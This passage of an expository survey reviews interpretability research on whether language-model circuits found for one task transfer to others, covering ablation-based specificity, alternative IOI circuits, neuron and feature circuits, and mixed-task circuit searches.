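Tasks often differ in vocabulary and format as well as in the skill they require, so a circuit that works on numerals could fail on another task just because that task uses words. Kisako and colleagues designed ten tasks to separate the effects of vocabulary and format from the effect of skill. In two of them, the model has to calculate the result of a short expression, written in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") in one task and in words in the other. In two more, the model only has to convert the same expressions from numerals to words or from words to numerals.

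Another pair of tasks compares the structure of arithmetic expressions with that of sentences. In one, the model has to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" is calculated first. In the other, it has to find the head word of the lowest phrase in a sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". The remaining tasks are word problems, subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernymy.

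The researchers used 500 prompt pairs per task and five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. They used EAP-IG to build circuits of three sizes: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task. The table gives some results for Qwen3-8B with 2.5% of the edges. Each row is one circuit, and the scores are F(A, B) before normalisation.

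| Circuit found for | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Order of operations | Sentence structure | Verb agreement | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Order of operations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
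| Sentence structure | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

Whether numbers were written as words or numerals made little difference to the calculation circuits. On sums in numerals, the circuit for sums in words scored 0.61 and the circuit for sums in numerals scored 0.60. These two circuits also had relatively high edge overlap, as did the two circuits for converting between numerals and words.

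The control for input form gave a less clear result. The circuit for sums in numerals scored 0.40 on spelling out the same expressions, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit, so identical expressions don't guarantee transfer. But the spelling circuit scored 0.48 on sums, 80% of the sums circuit's own score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that 2.5% of the edges is more than spelling requires and that the extra edges help with arithmetic. When they instead used the smallest sufficiently faithful circuits in Qwen3-8B, the conversion circuits transferred less well. Some of the apparent generality therefore came from circuit size, as with hypernymy in GPT-2 small.

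Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate, and this broadly held at all three circuit sizes in Qwen3-8B. The circuits for sums recovered almost nothing on agreement or pronouns, but the agreement and pronoun circuits recovered almost a quarter of the model's performance on sums. The circuits for order of operations and sentence structure performed poorly on each other's tasks, at 0.14 and 0.18, even though both tasks involve finding which parts of an expression belong together.

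Even the pronoun circuit scored 0.35 on order of operations, which may be partly due to the scoring method. When the right answer was "2 * 5", the researchers scored only the first token, "2". When they later scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, the agreement, pronoun and hypernymy circuits did worse on this task. Scores on the word problems are also hard to interpret, because Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of them and Llama-3.1-8B only 11.4%.

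Transfer between language tasks was uneven. In Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit scored 0.48 on pronouns and the pronoun circuit scored 0.22 on agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the pronoun circuit scored 0.94 on agreement. These results, along with the low medians for formal and functional tasks, suggest that sharing a domain does not reliably predict whether a circuit will transfer between two tasks. Transfer has been most reliable between nearly identical tasks, such as a calculation in numerals and the same calculation in words.

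Kisako and colleagues also found that some circuits performed fairly well on another task even though they shared few edges with that task's own circuit. They suggest that a small set of shared edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

### Which heads the tasks share

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, found that the most important attention heads in Gemma-9B were not the ones shared between tasks. One might expect otherwise if a few shared edges account for much of the performance. They looked for the heads behind three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is right, and whether a short word problem ends with the right number.

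Their method first finds the layers whose removal does the most damage. It then searches those layers for a set of heads, any ten of which are enough to restore at least a quarter of the lost performance. They measured performance with a simple classifier that reads the model's final-layer activations, so the score measures whether those activations contain the information, not whether the model would answer correctly.

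They ran the search 20 times per task and compared the heads it selected most often. With a loose cut-off that included weaker heads, the grammar and arithmetic sets overlapped by about 20%. With a stricter cut-off, the overlap fell to about 9%, slightly less than the 10% for arithmetic and word problems. Among the very strongest heads, there was almost no overlap between any of the tasks.

That pattern would help explain why circuits can share many heads and still fail on each other's tasks, since the shared heads may matter least. But the evidence is limited. Smaller sets of heads overlap less by chance, so the stricter cut-off could account for some of the decline in overlap. The selected heads also varied between runs, which led Chowdhary and colleagues to suggest that a task may have several equivalent circuits. They did not test one task's heads on another task, and they left the MLP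 blocks running, so a few important connections between MLP blocks could still serve several tasks, which would be consistent with Kisako and colleagues' suggestion.

### What a failed transfer rules out

If two circuits fail on each other's tasks, neither is universal for the pair. Kisako and colleagues tested 50 circuits, one for each of ten tasks in each of five models, each with 2.5% of the edges. Every circuit had an unnormalised score of 0.08 or less on at least one task. With a tolerance of 0.2, a universal circuit would have to score at least 0.8 on all ten, so none of the 50 is universal.

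Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others, because four of the ten circuits in Qwen3-8B scored below 0.8 even on their own tasks, including both circuits for sums. For those tasks, 2.5% of the edges may be too few for any circuit to perform well, or EAP-IG may have chosen the wrong edges.

A third circuit might still serve both tasks. The simplest candidate is the union of the two circuits that failed. Based on the average sizes in the study of formal and functional tasks, a circuit for subject-verb agreement and one for Colored Objects would together contain at most 3.71% of a model's edges, which is within a limit of 5%. However, the two might interfere with each other.

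There could also be a smaller shared circuit that neither search would find. Suppose a model has two equally good routes for copying a name, and only one of them can also copy a colour. A search that uses only IOI prompts could select either route. If it selects the one that cannot copy colours, the resulting circuit would fail on Colored Objects even though a circuit for both tasks exists. The search would have to score edges on both tasks at once to favour the shared route.

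## Removing the components that six tasks share

Two circuits can fail on each other's tasks and still share many components. To find out how much the tasks depend on those components, researchers can remove one task's circuit from the model and measure how much worse it does on other tasks. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (revised October 2026). They found that, for circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing its own. This was not true for circuits built from single neurons.

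### A circuit for every prompt

The five models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks had 1,000 prompts each. In three of them, the models added two-digit numbers, evaluated logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and did the IOI task. The other three were multiple-choice. In CopyColors, the model picks the colour of an object described in a short passage. The other two tasks were the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions.

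Most circuit searches average each part's score over a whole dataset. Li and Subramani instead scored the parts on each prompt separately and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit then contains the parts that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. This gives a measure of reuse across prompts:

reuse = size of the task circuit / size of one prompt's circuit

Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so each prompt's circuit has 24 components. If 22 components appear in at least half of those circuits, reuse is 22 / 24, or about 92%. The researchers repeated the procedure with MLP neurons, the individual units inside each block. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons, so each prompt's circuit has almost 24,000. The average task circuit has only 2,242, so reuse is about 9%.

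Neurons are a sensible smaller unit because an MLP block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which encourages training to store different information in different neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the individual numbers in the blocks' outputs.

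Li and Subramani scored parts with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a part's activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient as though the attention pattern and some other nonlinear steps were fixed. According to *RelP* (2025), the method's scores match the effects of actually replacing activations better than ordinary attribution patching scores do.

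To remove a circuit, the researchers set the outputs of all its parts to zero and let the rest of the model run. As a control, they removed a random set of the same size. They then computed a specificity gap for each task A:

specificity gap of A = accuracy A loses without its own circuit − average accuracy A loses without another task's circuit

If removing Addition's own circuit lowered its accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowered it by an average of 55, Addition's gap would be 5 points. Unlike the measure in *Slaying the Hydra*, this one compares each task only with itself, so it is less affected by some tasks being more fragile than others.

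### What the removals damaged

The table gives the results for the main setting. Reuse is a median, and the other two columns are averages over models and tasks. Necessity compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the random set, and 0 means no difference.

| Parts | Search method | Reuse across prompts | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
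| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, prompts of the same task use nearly the same components, and removing those components does much more damage than removing random ones. But it makes almost no difference which task's circuit one removes. RelP's component circuits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because removing them does only slightly more damage on average than removing a random set. The gap is about 13 points in both versions of Gemma and close to zero in the other three models.

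The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average component overlap of only 0.23, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Whether a component is in a circuit therefore seems to depend at least as much on the search method as on the task.

Addition was a partial exception. When each circuit contained only the top 1% of components, removing Addition's circuit in most of the models hurt performance on Addition more than removing other tasks' circuits did. In Llama-3.2-3B, Addition's circuit at this size has about six components and shares an average of one with another task's circuit, while the circuit for the hard ARC questions has seven and shares four. At 5% and above, Addition's circuit includes many more of the shared components and is no longer specific to Addition.

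In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues report a similar pattern for attention heads alone. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters extract eight kinds of fact from companies' annual filings, and removed the heads that mattered most for one kind. This broadly reduced accuracy on the other kinds too. But all eight tasks involve finding a fact in a long document, so it's less surprising that they need the same heads.

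### Why larger units overlap more

Some of the overlap between component circuits is unavoidable. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for Addition is 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. In the instruction-tuned version, circuits have about 23 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 23 blocks out of 26 would overlap by about 0.79. The actual overlaps in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00, so they are weak evidence that the tasks have anything in common. In both models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical, so removing one is the same experiment as removing the other.

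Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence. Its average task circuit contains about 20 of the 28 MLP blocks and 38 of the 672 heads. Random circuits with that mix would overlap by about 0.16. By Li and Subramani's counts, two real circuits share about 30 of the roughly 87 components that appear in either, an overlap of about 0.35. The tasks seem to favour the same components in this model, but the overlap is much closer to chance than it would appear if compared with 5%, the figure for random circuits chosen without regard to that mix.

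The neuron circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tasks, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. Even a low overlap can be well above chance, because two random circuits of the average size in Gemma-2-2B would overlap by about 0.005.

Researchers also remove much less of the model when they remove neurons instead of whole components. Removing 24 of Gemma's MLP blocks takes out 92% of its MLP neurons, whereas removing the average neuron circuit takes out less than 1%. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably do badly at most tasks, so some of the higher specificity of neuron circuits may come from their smaller size. The results at other sizes fit this explanation. When prompt circuits grew from 10% to 30% of the neurons, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.

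Low reuse across prompts is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that a task has no fixed set of important neurons or that most of the 24,000 neurons in a prompt's circuit hardly matter and change from prompt to prompt. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on prompts they had not used to find those neurons. They counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, and their sentences followed fixed templates, but the result is still good evidence that one small set of neurons can be enough for all the prompts of a simple task.

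### Circuits built from learned features

Li and Subramani also tried a third kind of unit in Gemma-2-2B, the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. The autoencoders here had about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers.

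The average feature circuit was about as specific as the average neuron circuit but had 226 features, about a tenth of the number of neurons. As a share of each task's normal accuracy, the average specificity gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Addition lost all of its accuracy when its own features were removed. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs when their own features were removed, but also lost 26% to 31% when another task's features were removed. So the tasks are only partly separate, even at the level of features.

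The researchers added back the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and left it unchanged when they removed features. This part accounted for 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer, so a good deal of shared information could have survived the removal.

On IOI, a circuit defined by what the prompts have in common would probably lack features it needs to do the task. Removing the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead removed each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell sharply, by 12 to 20. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

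### Seventeen components in all six circuits

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Six random circuits with the same numbers of MLP blocks would share only three or four blocks, so the small number of blocks to choose from does not fully explain the overlap.

To see what the three heads do, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attended from the last position. A head in layer 4 put 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. That marker is an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention though it carries little or no information about the prompt. A head in layer 9 divided its attention mainly between the marker and the rest of the prompt. On the multiple-choice tasks, it put more attention on the answer labels than about 90% of the model's heads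 did.

The remaining head, in layer 15, put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It attended mainly to the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% on the digits in Addition, 47% on the literals (words and values) in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in IOI.

### General infrastructure

Li and Subramani suggest three explanations for the shared components, which could all be partly true. One is that the model needs these components to process any text. MLP blocks might turn tokens into representations that later layers can use, or supply stored knowledge.

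Attention sinks are an example of infrastructure. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink completely made models consistently worse, although *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes research that treats heads dominated by sinks as dormant or redundant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that removing the first layer's MLP contribution at the first token eliminated attention sinks throughout LLaMA3 8B. Losing that MLP block could hurt performance on every task, even if the block played no part in choosing any task's answer.

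Zero ablation could exaggerate this kind of dependence. Sinks are linked to extremely large activations that behave like constants. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier finding that setting these activations to zero badly damages a model, while setting them to their average has almost no effect. If the shared components matter only because they supply constants, replacing their outputs with averages should do little harm.

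Li and Subramani checked this by replacing each output with its average at the same position over the task's altered prompts, which preserves anything that is the same in every prompt. The EAP-IG component circuits were just as necessary, at 0.59 compared with 0.56 under zero ablation, and their average specificity gap was still only 1.6 points. The missing constants therefore can't explain most of the damage. The circuits must carry information that varies between prompts, though this could be general information about the words in the prompt.

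### Several features in one component

The shared components could also contain different mechanisms for different tasks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. A single head or MLP block may therefore hold features for many unrelated tasks, and removing the whole component removes them all.

There is independent evidence that heads have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. The estimate is a judgement from reading examples and doesn't measure how much each role contributes to a particular task.

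The results for neurons and features are the best support for this explanation, since circuits made of smaller units were much more specific. But the neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out anything the tasks share in attention heads. Removing the neuron circuits also takes out much less of the model, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in specificity comes from separating features and how much from doing less damage overall.

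### The same computation on different tasks

The remaining explanation is that the model does the same useful computation on several tasks. The layer 15 head is the most promising candidate, because it seems to attend to the important tokens whether they are digits or names. But its attention pattern shows only where it gets information. The researchers did not test whether it copies the same kind of information on each task, or whether later components use its output in the same way.

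Merullo and colleagues found that their two circuits shared 78% of their heads. Their experiment with the inhibition heads was better evidence of reuse than this overlap, but they had picked tasks with similar solutions. Li and Subramani found substantial sharing between both related and unrelated tasks, so the amount of sharing alone can't show that two tasks use the same computation.

### Running the shared components alone

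None of these explanations implies that the shared components can do a task by themselves. Li and Subramani removed circuits from the model but did not run any circuit on its own, so their main results concern whether the circuits are necessary for the tasks. However, not every circuit met that test. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the component circuits for IOI and Boolean logic did no more damage to those tasks than removing random sets of components.

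The first version of their paper, from May 2026, reports a more direct test of the shared part, in which the researchers removed only the components that two circuits had in common. When they removed the part that Addition shared with other circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, the model lost about 97% of its accuracy on Addition and about 38% on average on the other tasks. This shows that the shared part is important to several tasks, but a model can also fail without a component that does very little on its own.

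*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent whether something is alive, shows how much the components necessary for a task can differ from those sufficient for it. Removing just the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits sufficient for the task were often large and spread throughout the model.

A universal circuit would almost certainly have to include the necessary core, so the core helps set a minimum size for it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 shared components are 2.4% of the model's 700. A circuit combining all six task circuits would have at most about 265 components, or 38%. Li and Subramani selected these components by score and always left the rest of the model running, so their experiments don't show whether even the combined circuit could do the six tasks.

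## Different circuits for the same task

When the circuits found for two tasks share few edges, the tasks may need different parts of the model, or each task may have many good circuits and the searches happened to return two that differ. To find out how likely the second explanation is, researchers have looked for several circuits that perform the same task.

### Every circuit in a small network

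Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, learned exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

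They then tried to interpret the neurons in each perfect circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. The average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, so identifying a circuit's parts was not enough to determine which algorithm it uses.

Larger networks had far more explanations, each a circuit paired with a reading of it. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38. With five, it was 910,000, though the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. The number fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from these counts how many circuits it has for each task. The problem also appeared in a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

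### Two circuits for IOI

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small and called the ones they found sheaves. A sheaf is a subgraph that contributes to the behaviour and can also sustain it alone when every edge outside the subgraph is set to zero. Patching, the more common test, fills those edges with values from an altered prompt, so the circuit has to do less on its own. With the same threshold, ACDC found IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges with patching and 2,195 with zeros.

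To find sheaves, they used a method called DiscoGP, which learns a mask by training, much as Edge Pruning does. Each edge has a score p between 0 and 1 for how strongly the search favours keeping it. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimises:

loss = fidelity + a × sparsity + b × completeness + c × overlap

The fidelity term is the circuit's error on the task. Sparsity is the sum of p over all edges, divided by the number of edges in the model, so it grows with every edge the circuit keeps. Completeness favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. Overlap is the sum of p over only the edges in the first circuit, divided by the same number. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. The penalty is therefore a × p for a new edge and (a + c) × p for a reused one, both divided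 by the number of edges in the model. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

For IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, and they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, though Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to chance. On eight other datasets, covering grammar and Python documentation, the overlaps were between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

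The two IOI circuits look much more alike when one counts components. They contain 68% and 73% of the components in the graph and overlap by 64%. Most of that overlap is due to their size, since random sets that large would overlap by about 54%.

The search can find different circuits even without the penalty. When only its random starting point changed, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%, and pairs for the other datasets overlapped by 20% to 26%. These overlaps are well above chance, but most of the edges still differ.

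Different circuits can succeed at the same task partly because of how success is measured. A circuit gets full marks if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, by any margin. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Requiring a closer match to the model's behaviour seems to leave fewer circuits to choose from.

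### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

The researchers repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for IOI, with an average of about 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

The searches found many different circuits, but these were concentrated in a limited part of the model. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Together, the circuits covered 23% of the model's edges, while random ones would cover about 44%.

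The 11 shared edges alone were over 90% accurate. The researchers tried every subset and found three edges that reached 86.7%. The first carries the input to the first MLP block, the second carries that block's output to an attention head in layer 10, and the third carries the head's output to the model's output.

This circuit probably works by a shortcut. It keeps only the input that determines what the head copies and zeroes the two that determine where the head attends, so the head must spread its attention evenly over the words. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. If it lowers a name's logit more when the name occurs more often, it will favour the name that occurs once, which in IOI is always the right answer. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a circuit can do well at IOI without the steps that made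 IOI a useful example of a circuit.

The researchers argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on IOI as a whole, but they did find good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. Whether an edge is indispensable can therefore depend on how many kinds of prompt one circuit has to handle. This matters for a universal circuit, which would have to handle every kind.

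### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a large model should have several faithful circuits with little overlap. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's logits on each prompt, apart from a small error. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions, so different sets of edges can have nearly the same effect.

To show that such matches must occur, they divide the space of possible sums into cells of width d. If each circuit has n edges and no edge changes a logit by more than B, the number of cells is at most

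K = (2nB/d + 1)^D

with 2nB/d rounded up to a whole number. D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits measured on each. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their summed contributions differ by at most d on every prompt. If the average cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one circuit, some cell must contain a pair with low overlap. Finally, a small change in the logits can't change the model's answer if the right answer leads by a wide enough margin.

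The argument has two gaps. Two circuits in the same cell behave like each other, but they could both be wrong. The proof avoids this by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what needs proving. It is also unclear whether there are enough circuits. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. With more than 156 prompts, the upper limit on the number of cells exceeds 2^156. In practice, the circuits may occupy far fewer cells because similar prompts have similar logits. The full graph also has many more edges, which allows more circuits. But the paper doesn't estimate either effect, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

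### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model had to repeat the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and a control condition drew words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. The study ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

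The circuits differed in structure, and in the four larger models those for rare words were slightly bigger. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other conditions. In the table, "overlap" is the average overlap between circuits for different frequency bands, and the "strict core" is the set of edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions.

| Model | Edge overlap | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Share of circuit accuracy kept by strict core |
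|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Overlap between circuits mostly falls as the models grow, but the circuits still work on one another's inputs. The smallest model is bad at the task even when intact. Word frequency explains little of the difference in structure. Two circuits from separate runs on the same frequency band overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more than circuits from different bands.

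In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the two rarer bands, a weakness that is not visible in the averages. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 92% on the common ones, but they were also larger, which probably helped.

The strict core performs badly in the largest model. The researchers also tested a looser majority core, made up of the edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this majority core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits.

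The two cores can differ so much because a model may have more than one way to do the same task. Suppose it can copy a word by either of two routes, and the search keeps the first route in three conditions and the second in the other two. Neither route is in all five circuits, so the strict core can't copy the word, but the majority core can because it contains the first route. Intersecting circuits can therefore hide a shared circuit, because the intersection discards any part that even one circuit replaces with a substitute.

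The same pattern appeared in subject-verb agreement. The majority core had between 28 and 367 edges and, in each model, kept nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on average. The strict core did much worse.

### A test with two known mechanisms

Circuits might transfer in these experiments because the test is too easy. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token determining which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

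Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLP blocks there did the reverse. When the researchers ran their full procedure on these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and were 58% accurate on each other's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

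The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. It doesn't rule out a single circuit that handles both rules. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the memory circuits had 29 to 47, so a circuit containing both might still be fairly small.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

The results for copying depend on edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Most studies use source-level evaluation, a looser test that keeps every edge leaving a selected component.

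In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. The looser source-level test put back connections that the search had removed, so a set of edges that could barely do the task looked almost complete. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

Source-level evaluation would be especially misleading for a universal circuit. Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits each contain less than 4% of the model's edges but more than two thirds of its components. Keeping every edge that leaves those components would probably restore well over half of the model's edges. The expanded circuit might perform well on many tasks, but only because it included most of the model.

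### Circuits that change with the sample

The methods behind most of the cross-task comparisons also return different circuits when the data change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole circuit search on each. They did this for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

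They report that small changes in the data or in the settings of EAP and its variants lead to very different circuits. The approximations in these methods are only part of the cause. On IOI, they measured the exact effect of replacing each edge's value and found that it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The average effect therefore depends on which prompts are sampled, and choosing a fixed number of top edges can turn small changes in the averages into large changes in the circuit.

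Chen and colleagues found that EAP returned different circuits for IOI when they changed only the names, and that these circuits performed relatively poorly. On the copying task in the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits had an accuracy of only 2% to 15%, while ACDC's circuits of the same size had 88% to 96%. Some of the failures to transfer between tasks could therefore be due more to the search method than to the model.

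### Overlap and the existence of a shared circuit

For a given size limit and tolerance, each task has a set of circuits that are small and faithful enough. Two tasks have a universal circuit exactly when their sets share a circuit. But a search returns only one circuit from each set, and the overlap between those two circuits doesn't determine whether the sets share one.

Low overlap between the circuits found for two tasks doesn't prove that the tasks need different circuits. Suppose a search on another task returned the second of the two IOI circuits, which has 1,289 edges. That circuit would do both tasks, even though its overlap with the first is only 4.1%.

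Low overlap between circuits for different tasks is less striking given that repeated searches on one task also find circuits with low overlap. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11 between tasks in larger models, while repeated DiscoGP searches on one task in GPT-2 small found circuits with overlaps of 0.19 to 0.26. The models and methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why overlap between tasks should be compared with overlap between repeated searches on one task.

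However, two tasks could each have thousands of faithful circuits and still not share one, because every circuit for one task could lack something the other task needs.

High overlap doesn't prove that a shared circuit exists either, because a few edges can decide whether a circuit works. When Chen and colleagues removed the three core edges from their IOI circuits, average accuracy fell from 99.6% to 52.3%, even though a circuit of average size still had 99.7% of its edges.

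## One circuit found from two tasks at once

A search on prompts from a single task keeps the edges that help with that task, whether or not they help with others. Rai and colleagues instead ran EAP-IG on a mixture of prompts from two tasks. The resulting circuit usually performed fairly well on both, even when the circuit found from each task alone failed on the other task.

### Mixing two tasks

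The researchers used IOI and three other tasks. In arithmetic, the model completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, it reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt.

For each pair of tasks, they built three datasets of 600 prompts each, one from each task and one split evenly between the two. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and kept the top 5% of edges as a circuit. They then scored all three circuits on 200 new prompts from each task separately, so that a high score on one task could not hide a low score on the other.

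A mixed dataset can produce a circuit for both tasks because EAP-IG averages each edge's score over all the prompts. If a fraction p of the prompts are entity binding and the rest are arithmetic, then:

edge's score on the mixture = (1 − p) × its average score on arithmetic + p × its average score on binding

In an even mixture, an edge that scores 0.10 on both arithmetic and binding scores 0.10 overall, while an edge that scores 0.10 on arithmetic and 0 on binding scores 0.05. Most edges matter little to either task, so 0.05 may still be in the top 5%. Mixing therefore favours edges that both tasks use, but the circuit can also include edges that only one of them uses.

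In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than a circuit with no edges would score. The binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit, which was no larger than either, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on binding.

The rise from 0.60 to 0.70 may not mean much, because entity binding scores in this model can differ by 9 to 13 points depending on which test prompts the researchers draw. The test is also fairly lenient for this task. The altered prompt keeps the whole list and changes only the letter in the last sentence, so the rest of the model still carries information about which object is in which box. For arithmetic, the altered prompt is an unrelated sum, so the circuit has to supply both numbers.

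### Where the mixed circuit's edges come from

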